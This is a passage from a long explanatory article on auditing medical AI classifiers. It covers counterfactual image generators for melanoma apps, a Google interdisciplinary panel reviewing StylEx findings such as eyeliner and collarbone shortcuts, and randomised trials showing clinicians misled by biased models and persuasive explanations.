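| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Accepted sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Accepted sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | May reflect sun damage |
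| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic photographs, sometimes towards malignant in ordinary ones | May reflect the place on the body |
| Pink tint | Depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant in ordinary photographs | Could be shadow, lighting or skin colour |

The classifiers responded more similarly to changes in the lesion than to changes in the surrounding skin. ModelDerm was the exception, because a darker lesion lowered its score for dermoscopic photographs, which were not in its training data. Dermatologists would expect a darker lesion to raise the score.

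A classifier can rely on medically sound features and still be wrong. Scanoma classified one benign lesion as malignant partly because of its dark colour and atypical pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons.

Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant also takes medical knowledge, and the answer is not always clear. No established guideline for diagnosing melanoma mentions brown spots on the surrounding skin. But sun exposure is a risk factor, and DeGrave cites a study that found sun damage more often around melanomas than around benign moles. A classifier that responds to brown spots may therefore be using a real but indirect sign of melanoma.

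In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior authors, suggested that hair might affect a classifier's output because its training set happened to include many melanomas on hairy skin, which would lead it to associate hair with cancer. This could explain some of the results for ordinary photographs, but in dermoscopic images hair usually made a cancer prediction less likely. Counting the melanomas on hairy skin in the training data would test the explanation, though not for the two apps, whose training data are unknown.

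### From one mole to a test of colour

In one example, Scanoma scored a dermoscopic photograph of a mole at 0.82, above its threshold of 0.5. The generator produced a benign version that scored 0.08 and a malignant one that scored 0.94. In the benign version, the mole was lighter and more even in colour, and the surrounding skin had fewer brown spots.

The generator changed pixels in ways that moved the score, but it did not label the changes. A dermatologist can recognise two separate changes, one in an accepted sign of melanoma and one in a possible sign of sun damage. This leads to the hypothesis that brown spots raise Scanoma's score. Testing it would require removing the spots, leaving the mole unchanged and running Scanoma again. DeGrave writes that existing editing methods could not reliably make such isolated edits for most of the features. The pair of images therefore does not show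 whether, or how much, the spots contributed to the fall from 0.82 to 0.08.

The researchers could complete the last step for the pink tint. The dermatologists had recorded it separately from erythema (reddened skin), and it often covered the whole picture. This suggested a difference in lighting or camera settings rather than in the patient. The researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic photographs by a fixed amount and ran the classifiers again. Making the pictures pinker lowered DeepDerm's score and raised Scanoma's, as the altered pairs had suggested. The largest average change was a 0.17 fall in DeepDerm's score. Two other ways of shifting the colours gave similar results.

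The same approach failed for darker surrounding skin. The team changed the brightness of the ordinary photographs in three ways, which led to considerably different conclusions. It is still unclear whether the classifiers respond to the patient's skin colour or only to the lighting. This matters because a classifier that treats dark skin as a sign of cancer would make different errors depending on the patient's skin colour.

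Recognising the pink tint also required the dermatologists' expertise least, since anyone can see that a picture is pink. Without dermatologists, the researchers could not have tested features that take training to recognise, such as an atypical pigment network.

Some features can be tested more directly on patients. DeGrave describes a study in which researchers ran a European-approved classifier before and after marking the skin with surgical ink. The marks reduced the share of benign lesions it classified correctly from 84.1% to 45.8%, according to *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026).

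### What two readers can settle

The dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature mattered to a classifier and in which direction, but not on how often it changed. DeGrave therefore advises against comparing the percentages closely. Another pair of experts might also have noticed different things or grouped them differently. A dermoscopy specialist, for instance, might concentrate on the traditional signs.

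The agreement between the two dermatologists is somewhat less independent than it seems, because they chose from a shared list after the first stage. They also co-wrote the study. Hiding the order of the pictures and the classifier's name reduces the risk that their expectations affected the results, but two people with similar training can still overlook the same things.

The study also compared each dermatologist with each classifier, using Cohen's kappa. This measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

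κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two pictures to choose from, chance agreement is about 50%, so κ is 0.6 if a dermatologist and a classifier pick the same picture as more malignant in 80% of pairs, and −0.2 if they do so in 40%. ModelDerm's κ was negative for dermoscopic photographs, which is consistent with its reversed response to dark lesions. Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists on both kinds of photograph, but other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier can apparently respond to the features doctors expect and still be worse than others at finding melanoma.

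The audit had no group of lay readers for comparison, so it cannot show how much the dermatologists' training added. It also depends on features that people can name, so it may miss patterns that a classifier uses but dermatologists have no words for. DeGrave also suspects that the image generator rarely changes the size of a lesion, because similar networks struggle to alter large shapes.

### Generators that aim to change one feature

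Many newer methods use diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. *DifCluE* (2025) is designed to separate the different ways in which a lesion can look like melanoma, instead of producing a single altered version. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses the diffusion model as the classifier, so the classifier can produce its own altered images. This approach would not help someone auditing an existing app. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) works out the changes from the classifier alone, without a separate generator.

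Altered images have become more realistic. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal images, eye specialists could hardly tell them from real ones. But a realistic image may still contain changes unrelated to the classifier's score.

Rahman and colleagues tested this problem more directly. They first named the features, using seven signs from a melanoma checklist, and then trained one diffusion model with a separate control for each sign. Turning up a control should add that sign without changing the rest of the image. They could then run any classifier on the altered images.

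The controls did not isolate the signs. Only four of the seven raised their own sign more than any other control did. One of these four, the pigmentation control, increased the blue-white veil (a bluish haze over the lesion) by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation by only 3.2, as measured by a separate network. Before the researchers corrected a colour fault in the generator, about 80% of the pictures in one test also had colours outside the normal range for real photographs.

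To test whether the audit worked despite this, the researchers trained classifiers to detect a single sign, so they knew which control should have the largest effect. The first attempt failed for the blue-white veil because the test was flawed. Only 41 of 33,126 photographs had a veil score of at least 0.5. The two groups of training photographs differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil, and the audit correctly detected this difference. The researchers then matched the training photographs on the other six signs. The audit identified the right sign for all 16 new classifiers, and TCAV did so for 11.

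They also audited 18 classifiers that were trained on shuffled diagnoses and so had learned nothing useful about melanoma. Many still responded to the controls, and 11 responded most to pigmentation, though only weakly. Without this comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken such a response for a finding.

Real melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly. Turning pigmentation from its lowest to its highest setting raised the score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection, by an average of 3.12 in log-odds, which would turn a risk of 10% into 72%. This result supports the main finding of the 2023 audit with a different generator and different classifiers. However, the image changes that Rahman and colleagues could measure explained only 10% to 29% of the variation in the classifiers' responses. No dermatologist examined the images, so some of the remaining variation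 may come from changes that an expert could have named.

### Software that names the features

Rahman and colleagues used software to label the signs in each photograph, which saves the hours that the two dermatologists spent and makes much larger audits possible. Members of the 2023 team helped to develop one such tool, MONET. Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) explains that it connects pictures of skin diseases to medical terms. According to *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, its developers trained it on medical literature and textbooks and propose using its labels to audit both datasets and classifiers. This could partly solve the problem of unrecorded attributes, since an auditor could search for photographs that contain hair or a purple pen mark.

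However, the labels contain errors that carry over into the audit. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combines 20,411 records from four collections, with labels for 48 visual features. Clinicians labelled two of the collections, and for the other two a language model extracted the features from experts' captions. Captions mostly mention what is present, so the model may record a feature as absent when the writer did not mention it. The researchers say that people still need to verify these labels.

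They left out Derm1M, a much larger collection of skin images and text, because about 90% of its captions were exact duplicates of others. *Derm1M* (2025) reports that models trained on the collection clearly outperform earlier ones, but good average performance does not guarantee that the label for a particular feature is right.

Even a long list of features may miss some visible patterns. When Wermelinger and colleagues sorted skin conditions into nine groups, a model that used the 48 features reached an AUC of 0.856, and one that used an image network's own signals reached 0.891. The difference may come from such missed patterns or from errors in the labels.

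Accuracy also varies widely between features. Rahman and colleagues tested their second labelling network on 200 photographs that experts at another centre had labelled. It recognised streaks, the blue-white veil and signs of regression (areas where a lesion has faded) well, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92. Its AUC for distinguishing atypical from typical pigment networks was 0.58, little better than guessing. An audit that relied on this labelling network would be least reliable for atypical pigment networks, a sign that the dermatologists had found in the pictures from three of the five classifiers.

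## Panels of experts from several disciplines

The dermatologists in the melanoma audit noticed that a pink tint changed the classifiers' scores, but explaining the tint required thinking about lamps and cameras, not skin. A model may use a pattern because of the equipment, how a clinic selects its patients, or who can get to a clinic, and a specialist in the disease may know little about these. Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI*, therefore propose that people from several fields review such findings together. Courtney Lyles, a health policy researcher at UC Davis, led the journal version, published in *Social Science and Medicine* in 2026.

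Their argument starts with a limit of explanation methods, which can show that a prediction changes when the bones on an X-ray look brighter, but not why bright bones and the label go together in one hospital's data. Diet, the settings of the X-ray machine and the choice of patients could all produce the same images and the same model, so further inspection of the model would not tell them apart. The remedy depends on the cause, because a developer can keep a pattern that is a sign of disease but may need different training data if the pattern comes from the machine.

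People who see a pattern tend to explain it with a cause, often one from their own field. Bennett and colleagues worry most about biological explanations for social facts. Their historical example is "drapetomania", a disease that 19th-century doctors invented to explain why enslaved people ran away.

In the pneumonia project, doctors on their own could suggest a cause for the asthma pattern. Bennett and colleagues offer a case study from Google as evidence that experts from several disciplines together find causes that one specialist would miss.

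### How StylEx separates visual attributes

The panel reviewed findings from *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023; published in *eBioMedicine* in 2024). Its method, StylEx, also alters images to change a classifier's prediction. StylEx is meant to change one feature at a time, whereas the generators in the melanoma audit could change several at once.

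An encoder E turns an image x into a list of numbers, and a generator G turns the list back into an image. Training reduces the sum of three penalties:

L = L_adv + 0.1 L_rec + 0.1 L_cls

L_adv keeps the images realistic, as L_real did in the melanoma audit. L_rec measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original, and L_cls measures how much the classifier's prediction differs between the two. Suppose a classifier predicts a 70% chance of low haemoglobin from a photograph of a patient's eye, but 40% from the rebuilt image, which lacks the patient's eyeliner. L_cls is then 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) = 0.18. If restoring the eyeliner brings the prediction back to 70%, this penalty falls to zero. The generator therefore learns to draw details that affect the classifier's prediction, even if they cover few pixels.

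The generator has 5,952 internal controls. Lang and colleagues discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They turned each of the others up and down by four standard deviations on 1,000 images, half from each class, and recorded how often the predicted probability moved by more than 0.15. A control qualified if this happened in more than about 10% of the images in both classes, or about 20% in one class. They adjusted these cut-offs for each classifier, and between three and nine attributes remained.

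In a class of 500 images, 20% is 100 images, so an attribute can qualify even if it hardly affects the prediction for most patients. One control may also change two visible features together, because none of the three penalties prevents this.

Training the generator took eight days on four specialised chips. Lang and colleagues say that the method works well on standardised images such as X-rays but can perform poorly on skin photographs, where background, lighting and camera position vary.

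### Eight predictions and nine reviewers

The photographs of the outside of the eye came from 49,025 people with diabetes in a Los Angeles County screening programme, which mainly serves uninsured and low-income patients. The retinal photographs came from 62,631 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research project. The chest X-rays used to predict whether an image was abnormal came from 228,108 patients in India and the United States, and those used to predict recorded race came from 47,621 patients at a Boston hospital.

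| Images | Prediction | AUC | Attributes found | Attributes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Poor blood sugar control | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Outer eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
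| Chest X-ray | Black race | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |
| All | | | 42 | 15 |

Some predictions served as checks on the method. StylEx found spoke-shaped opacities in the lens, which ophthalmologists already know are a sign of cataract. It also found that an enlarged heart made an X-ray more likely to be classified as abnormal.

Lang and colleagues wanted each classifier to have an AUC above roughly 0.8, so they could be confident it had learned something relevant. Four fell short, two by a wide margin. The attributes for those four still describe what the classifiers respond to, but are weaker evidence about patients.

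The panel did not have time to discuss all 42 attributes, so one expert for each kind of image chose which to cover, preferring changes that were clear, distinct from one another and physiologically plausible. Selecting for plausibility is a poor way to find shortcuts, because a shortcut may well look implausible to a doctor. Lang and colleagues also mention attributes that the experts could see changing but could not describe or explain.

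The nine panel members were a radiologist, two ophthalmologists, two machine-learning engineers, a biomedical scientist, a specialist in how people use technology, and two epidemiologists who study health equity. All worked for Google as employees or contractors. Bennett and colleagues recommend choosing members for their knowledge of the type of data, the places that collected it, the field that will use the findings, the design of health services or devices, and causal inference.

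The panel reviewed each attribute in four phases. The clinicians and engineers first described the visible change in plain words and considered medical explanations. The social scientists and the technology specialist then read these notes and looked for other explanations, such as flaws in the data. Next, the whole panel discussed why the attribute might help the classifier. Finally, they agreed on one of four categories: a known association, a known association that needs further statistical work, a new association, or a probable case of bias or confounding. Confounding means that another factor, such as age, influences both the attribute and the outcome.

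The panel placed the link between smoking and wider retinal veins in the second category. Earlier research had reported this link, but smokers also have more heart disease and diabetes, which can affect the eye.

Written prompts reminded the members to consider matters such as insurance, appointment length, the room where the device stands and how patients interact with it.

### Collarbones on bedside X-rays

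UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI in health* lists three questions for a panel: whether a pattern could come from differences in the dataset, from how patients interact with medical devices, or from a social rather than a medical cause. All three questions apply to the finding that the race classifier was more likely to predict that a patient was Black when the collarbones appeared lower relative to the tops of the lungs.

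The radiologist, who knew the device, suggested an explanation. Patients who can stand usually have their X-ray in the radiology department, with the beam entering from behind. For patients in bed, staff bring a portable machine and the beam enters from the front, which often makes the collarbones appear higher. The classifier might therefore be detecting which patients had a bedside X-ray.

On the social question, the panel expected Black patients to have higher collarbones on X-rays, because Black Americans have higher hospitalisation rates and would therefore have more bedside X-rays, but the classifier had learned to associate them with lower collarbones. The panel also considered curvature of the spine, which can lower the collarbones on an X-ray, but the known differences in bone density again suggested higher collarbones in Black patients.

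*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024), a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports a check of the explanation based on counts of the images in the dataset. Bedside views made up 68.9% of the X-rays of Black patients and 75.9% of those of White patients. The smaller share among Black patients fits the lower collarbones.

The bedside explanation may be correct for the collarbones, but the difference in views accounts for hardly any of the classifier's ability to predict race. In the same counts, bedside views made up 75.1% of the images from all patients who were not Black. Guessing race from the type of view alone would give an AUC of about 0.53, while the classifier reached 0.961.

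The panel suggested repeating the analysis on images from a single source. If collarbone position still affected predictions among bedside X-rays alone, the type of view could not fully explain the effect. Lang and colleagues do not report this test, and they say a complete explanation needs further work.

### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

In the best-known finding, thicker and denser eyeliner on the upper lid raised the predicted chance that a patient had low haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Both papers describe eyeliner, though people sometimes retell the finding with mascara.

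A doctor on the panel suggested that the eyeliner was a proxy for sex, because more women wear it and women tend to have lower haemoglobin than men. The researchers had some evidence for this, since they had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and adding eyeliner raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. Bennett and colleagues report the more specific suggestion that menstruation causes the low haemoglobin. This probably doesn't explain it for most of the women, because half of the patients in the eye dataset were older than 57.

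Even without a panel, people would suspect that eyeliner is not a symptom of anaemia, and Lang and Cole-Lewis call the result "retrospectively obvious". The social scientists contributed by asking where else the pattern would hold. The attribute showed black eyeliner, which might stand out less on darker skin, and some people use lighter or metallic colours.

The panel also proposed running the model on data divided by sex. This would be a good test, because sex cannot explain a difference among women. If eyeliner still predicted low haemoglobin in women, the panel would need another explanation, perhaps age. Neither paper reports the result of such a test.

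### What each field contributed

Lang and colleagues claim that their approach revealed associations that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed. The best evidence for this is a set of examples in the paper's supplement that records who suggested what.

| Pattern | Medical experts' first idea | What others added |
|---|---|---|
| Wider retinal veins predict smoking | Heart disease linked to smoking | Other social and environmental factors |
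| More visible bones predict Black race | Differences in bone density | Environment and nutrition may affect density |
| Eyeliner predicts low haemoglobin | Eyeliner stands in for sex | Skin tone, eyeliner colour, age |
| A thicker ring around the cornea predicts better blood sugar control | The ring comes with age, so control should be worse | The sickest patients leave the screening programme |

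The medical experts themselves suggested the main non-medical explanation for the eyeliner, as well as the type of view as an explanation for the collarbones. Most of the additions in the first three rows are broad. For example, it is almost certainly true that social factors may also affect smokers' health, but a developer can't use this to decide what to check.

The last row is better evidence for involving other people. Its explanation is specific and came from discussions with researchers who had worked on that dataset. An ophthalmologist would have no particular reason to know which patients the programme referred elsewhere. But this is knowledge of one programme's records, and an auditor might have obtained it by asking whoever ran the programme.

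Another audit shows how developers can misinterpret results without such help. In *A practical framework for auditing fairness in medical AI*, Oprescu, Vindel-Alfageme and colleagues also say that AI specialists, health professionals and social scientists should interpret audits together. However, they report no panel for their own example, a model that predicts death from COVID-19, built from the records of 2,145 patients in Spanish hospitals. The model predicted higher mortality for men, which they call a genuine bias that needs correcting. But 16.2% of the men in the training data died, compared with 11.6% of the women, so the model may have learned a real difference. An epidemiologist would probably have raised this possibility, even without a full panel.

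### Explanations that come after the result

The corneal ring also shows a weakness of panels: they can explain a result after the fact even when they expected the opposite. The medical experts first saw the ring without knowing which way it moved the prediction, and they expected a thicker ring to go with higher blood sugar. After they learned that the opposite was true, the panel discussed it and suggested that the sickest patients may leave the programme, so the older patients who remain are unusually healthy.

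The researchers checked this against plots of blood sugar and eye disease by age, but the plots could look much the same if younger patients controlled their diabetes less well. Records of the patients who left would be a better test.

The panel found similar reversals with the collarbones and with a retinal attribute that predicted sex. More visible blood vessels beneath the retina made the classifier more likely to predict a man, while earlier research suggested the reverse. In all three cases, the panel suggested that the mix of patients in the dataset caused the reversal. This may be correct, but every dataset has an unusual mix of patients in some respect, so the same explanation could be given for any reversal.

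An inconsistency in the paper illustrates how flexible such explanations can be. According to its results section and the panel's notes, darker, over-exposed X-rays were more likely to count as abnormal. The discussion and the abstract report the opposite, including the abstract that Lang and colleagues published in the journal. The panel's explanation was that bedside X-rays come from sicker patients and vary more in exposure. This explanation could fit either version of the result, because the notes describe bedside images as sometimes over-exposed and sometimes under-exposed.

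A panel can also be stricter with one kind of explanation than with another. In the race classifier, larger upper lungs lowered the predicted chance that a patient was Black. A clinician pointed out that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) enlarges the lungs and is more common in White populations. The panel decided that the finding was probably confounded, because Black patients are less likely to be screened and diagnosed. Missed diagnoses would make the published rates of COPD unreliable, but they would not change how large the lungs look on an X-ray. Screening could explain the attribute only if it affected which patients had X-rays in the dataset.

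The panel was more cautious about bone density. It accepted that average density differs between racial groups, but said the data could not show whether biology, nutrition or the environment was responsible.

Lang and colleagues anticipate such objections by calling the panel's conclusions hypotheses. They say that their method does not establish causes, and Bennett and colleagues say that each hypothesis needs further quantitative research. On this view, a panel helps researchers choose what to test next, and a wrong guess wastes only the time spent testing it. This is reasonable as long as somebody runs the tests, which Bennett and colleagues admit may be difficult because few datasets record the social and geographical conditions that the hypotheses concern.

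Members may also disagree, and neither paper reports how often they did. Lang and colleagues write that they did not force a consensus and recorded competing explanations when several were plausible. But the social scientists read the clinicians' notes before adding their own, so some of the agreement may reflect the clinicians' influence. The two dermatologists in the melanoma audit avoided part of this problem by working separately. Bennett and colleagues add that a panel needs a skilled facilitator to keep members from relying on their status.

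### Patients and community members

No patient or community representative sat on the Google panel. Bennett and colleagues say that its members had varied backgrounds by chance, and that they should have deliberately recruited Black panellists with experience of racism because the study was partly about race. They would count living with an illness, or helping others to get care, as expertise in the field where the findings apply. UC Davis Health makes the same recommendation.

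Patients know some things about how data are produced that neither the images nor the records contain. Bennett and colleagues mention that someone who cannot stand or lift their arms may need a different imaging procedure. A patient in that position could explain what staff did instead. Someone who attends the eye clinic might know whether staff ask people to remove their make-up, which would help explain the eyeliner.

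An opinion piece in Scientific American describes a related mistake in medical research. A talk left its audience with the impression that the typical Black woman in a study did not care about her condition. The writer argues that nobody had considered how these women lived, worked and travelled, and suggests that longer-acting drugs or care without travel might have suited them better. A patient on the research team could have pointed this out before anyone drew that conclusion.

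These are good reasons to expect patients to help, but the Google study cannot show that they do. Any small group of patients will also know only some clinics and circumstances, just as a radiologist knows only some hospitals, so the choice of patients depends on whom the dataset covers. For the eye photographs, that would mean inviting low-income people with diabetes in Los Angeles, most of them Hispanic.

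### What a fair test would look like

The Google study had no comparison group and no planted flaw, so it cannot show how many problems the panel missed or whether a smaller group would have done as well. In *MiMICRI*, which replaces anatomical structures in heart images, experts found the results useful for reasoning about a model's predictions but had doubts about their plausibility and trustworthiness. The experts' opinions do not show how many faults they would find.

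A fair test could use 20 X-ray classifiers, half of them with a planted flaw. One flaw might be that most of the abnormal training images came from portable machines. Some teams would consist only of clinicians, some only of engineers, and some of people from several fields, including patients. All teams would have the same number of members and the same amount of time. The organisers would count how many flaws each team found, how many false alarms it raised on the sound classifiers, and whether the checks it proposed would have settled whether a classifier was flawed.

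Members should also write down their ideas before they meet. If the pooled notes revealed as many flaws as the discussion, a hospital could skip the meeting. The test would need several teams of each kind, because nine people reviewing 15 attributes together count as only one panel.

Social causes are harder to plant than technical ones, but researchers could plant one by removing some diagnoses from the records of patients who live far from a hospital. They could then train a model on the remaining data and see which teams work out that access to care explains the pattern.

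A cheaper test would address only hindsight. The organisers would hide the direction of every attribute, as Lang and colleagues did at first for the corneal ring, and ask the panel to predict it. With 15 attributes, a panel that guessed would get seven or eight right on average, and 12 or more less than 2% of the time. The organisers would have to leave out well-known signs such as cataract spokes, because any ophthalmologist would get them right. They could also tell some panels the true direction and others the reverse. If both groups were equally confident in explaining what they had been told, their explanations would be little help in deciding what the model had learned.

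## What happens when clinicians are shown explanations

The Google panel could study many altered images and discuss each pattern in several stages. A doctor treating a patient usually sees one prediction, perhaps with a heat map beside it, and has little time to decide. An expert who inspects a model before use checks it for flaws and can compare its behaviour across hundreds of patients, while the treating doctor has to work out what is wrong with one patient and whether to believe the model this time.

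Inspectors can misjudge explanations too. A survey of 197 data scientists indicated that they over-trusted and misused interpretability tools, and that few could accurately describe what the tools displayed. But most experiments on explanations in medicine test people making a diagnosis.

The main danger for clinicians is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when their own judgement would have been better. Malcom and Smith write in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the FDA has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. This assumes that a clinician who sees a bad reason will reject the prediction.

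### Biased models of respiratory failure

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested that assumption in a randomised trial, published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each received up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

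The first two cases came without a model's prediction, to measure how accurate the clinicians were on their own. The next six came with predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone. The accuracies in the table are the starting accuracy of 73.0% plus the reported changes.

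| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. This is consistent with anything from slight harm to recovery of more than half of the loss. Even with the largest recovery in that range, clinicians would have done better without the biased models.

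Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the problem, because the maps showed the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. For patients over 80, the maps could mark areas of low bone density. To interpret such a map, a clinician has to realise that low bone density is a sign of age and that the model may be using age instead of signs of pneumonia. Someone in a hurry may conclude that the map is poor, which is understandable because heat maps often miss the disease even when the model's diagnosis is right.

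The Hospitalist also reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often accepted diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have. The trial was an online survey, so participants could not examine a patient or ask a colleague to look at the X-ray. They were also younger than average for their professions, and they were not radiologists, who might have understood the maps better.

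Another option is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, also on acute respiratory failure. Clinicians who saw inaccurate predictions chose the right treatment 55% of the time, compared with 62% for those who were not shown them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Withholding predictions also led to more false negatives among clinicians with no experience of AI, who may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers knew which predictions were inaccurate, whereas a hospital's software would have to estimate which ones were likely to be wrong.

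### Skin diagnoses by lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in one experiment in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; journal version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026). Some participants saw only a model's diagnosis and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

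In the first study, 623 people without medical training each judged 12 photographs, half of melanomas and half of harmless moles. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model classified ten correctly and two incorrectly. With the model's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Accuracy rose by 11 points on the harmless moles but by only about one point on the melanomas.

The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the model's answer.

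| Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the model more, whether or not it was right. The explanations rarely described signs that were absent from the photograph. More often, they applied a real criterion to an unclear case, such as by calling a harmless but irregular mole asymmetrical. A reader without training cannot tell how much asymmetry is normal.

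Whether the written explanations help on average depends on how often the model is right. If it is right in a share p of cases, and people react as they did in this study, the average change in accuracy is

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

This gives the observed gain of 7.7 points when p is 10/12, and a loss of 3.9 points when the model is right only half the time. The break-even accuracy is 61%, compared with 63% for the bare prediction. Above about 58% accuracy, the written explanation gives a better result than the bare prediction. Ghassemi, one of the researchers, similarly told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurt performance more than a right one helped, and that people gained overall only because the team had trained very good models.

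But an average over all patients can hide a group for whom the model is nearly always wrong (p is close to zero), such as the patients over 80 in Jabbour's trial. For these patients, a persuasive explanation only adds to the harm.

In the second study, 153 primary care doctors wrote down up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. The model was expected to get 9.5 of the 12 right. Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, and the model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the model was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied on their own expertise and resisted the model's errors.

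The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall by more than 11.5 percentage points. Accuracy also stays the same when a doctor swaps one wrong diagnosis for the model's wrong diagnosis, even though the doctor has been misled. Counting how often doctors adopted the model's wrong diagnosis would have been a better test.

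The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, defined as people who got every case wrong that the model got wrong. This measure has a similar problem, because it can include people who ignored the model. Every doctor saw at least two such cases. A doctor who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting two such cases wrong and being counted as deferential. The definition also partly explains the finding that deferential people were less accurate to begin with. A lay person who ignored the model would get two cases wrong 25% of the time with an accuracy of 50%, but only 4% of the time with an accuracy of 80%.

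Comparing the doctors with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence for the value of expertise. The students relied more on the model, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the task was the same, its difficulty cannot explain the difference. A higher proportion of students were also deferential, although some of that difference may again reflect lower skill rather than greater trust.

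The doctors gained 25.8 points from the bare prediction and 17.7 from the prediction with a written explanation. On average they did best without an explanation, as Zewe reports, but the difference could be due to chance, because its interval ran from 20.7 points in favour of the bare prediction to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanation. Doctors who read the written explanations also appeared better at judging when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model.

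### Seeing the model's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the model's answer. Half made a diagnosis before seeing it, and the other half saw it straight away, then reconsidered the case with the answer hidden. After both rounds, accuracy was about the same in the two groups, for lay people and for doctors.

The researchers nevertheless recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, because seeing it first increased the share of deferential participants in most comparisons. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who read written explanations. Xu calls this "particularly strong deference" in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. But each of the eight combinations of explanation and order included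 only about 19 of the 153 doctors, so the increase corresponds to three or four people.

Earlier research on diagnostic software suggests the opposite. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that suggestions improve accuracy when doctors get them before forming a hypothesis, but do little afterwards. Both findings could be true, because a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may be harder to influence with advice, good or bad. The better order would then depend on how often the model is right and how good the doctor is without it.

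### Written reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues studied which format of written AI advice helps doctors most. They asked 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The cases came from a series of image puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group got no advice, and the other three each got advice from GPT-4 in a different format, with its errors left in.

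| Format of advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. GPT-4 never gave correct step-by-step reasoning for a wrong diagnosis, so that row has a single figure.

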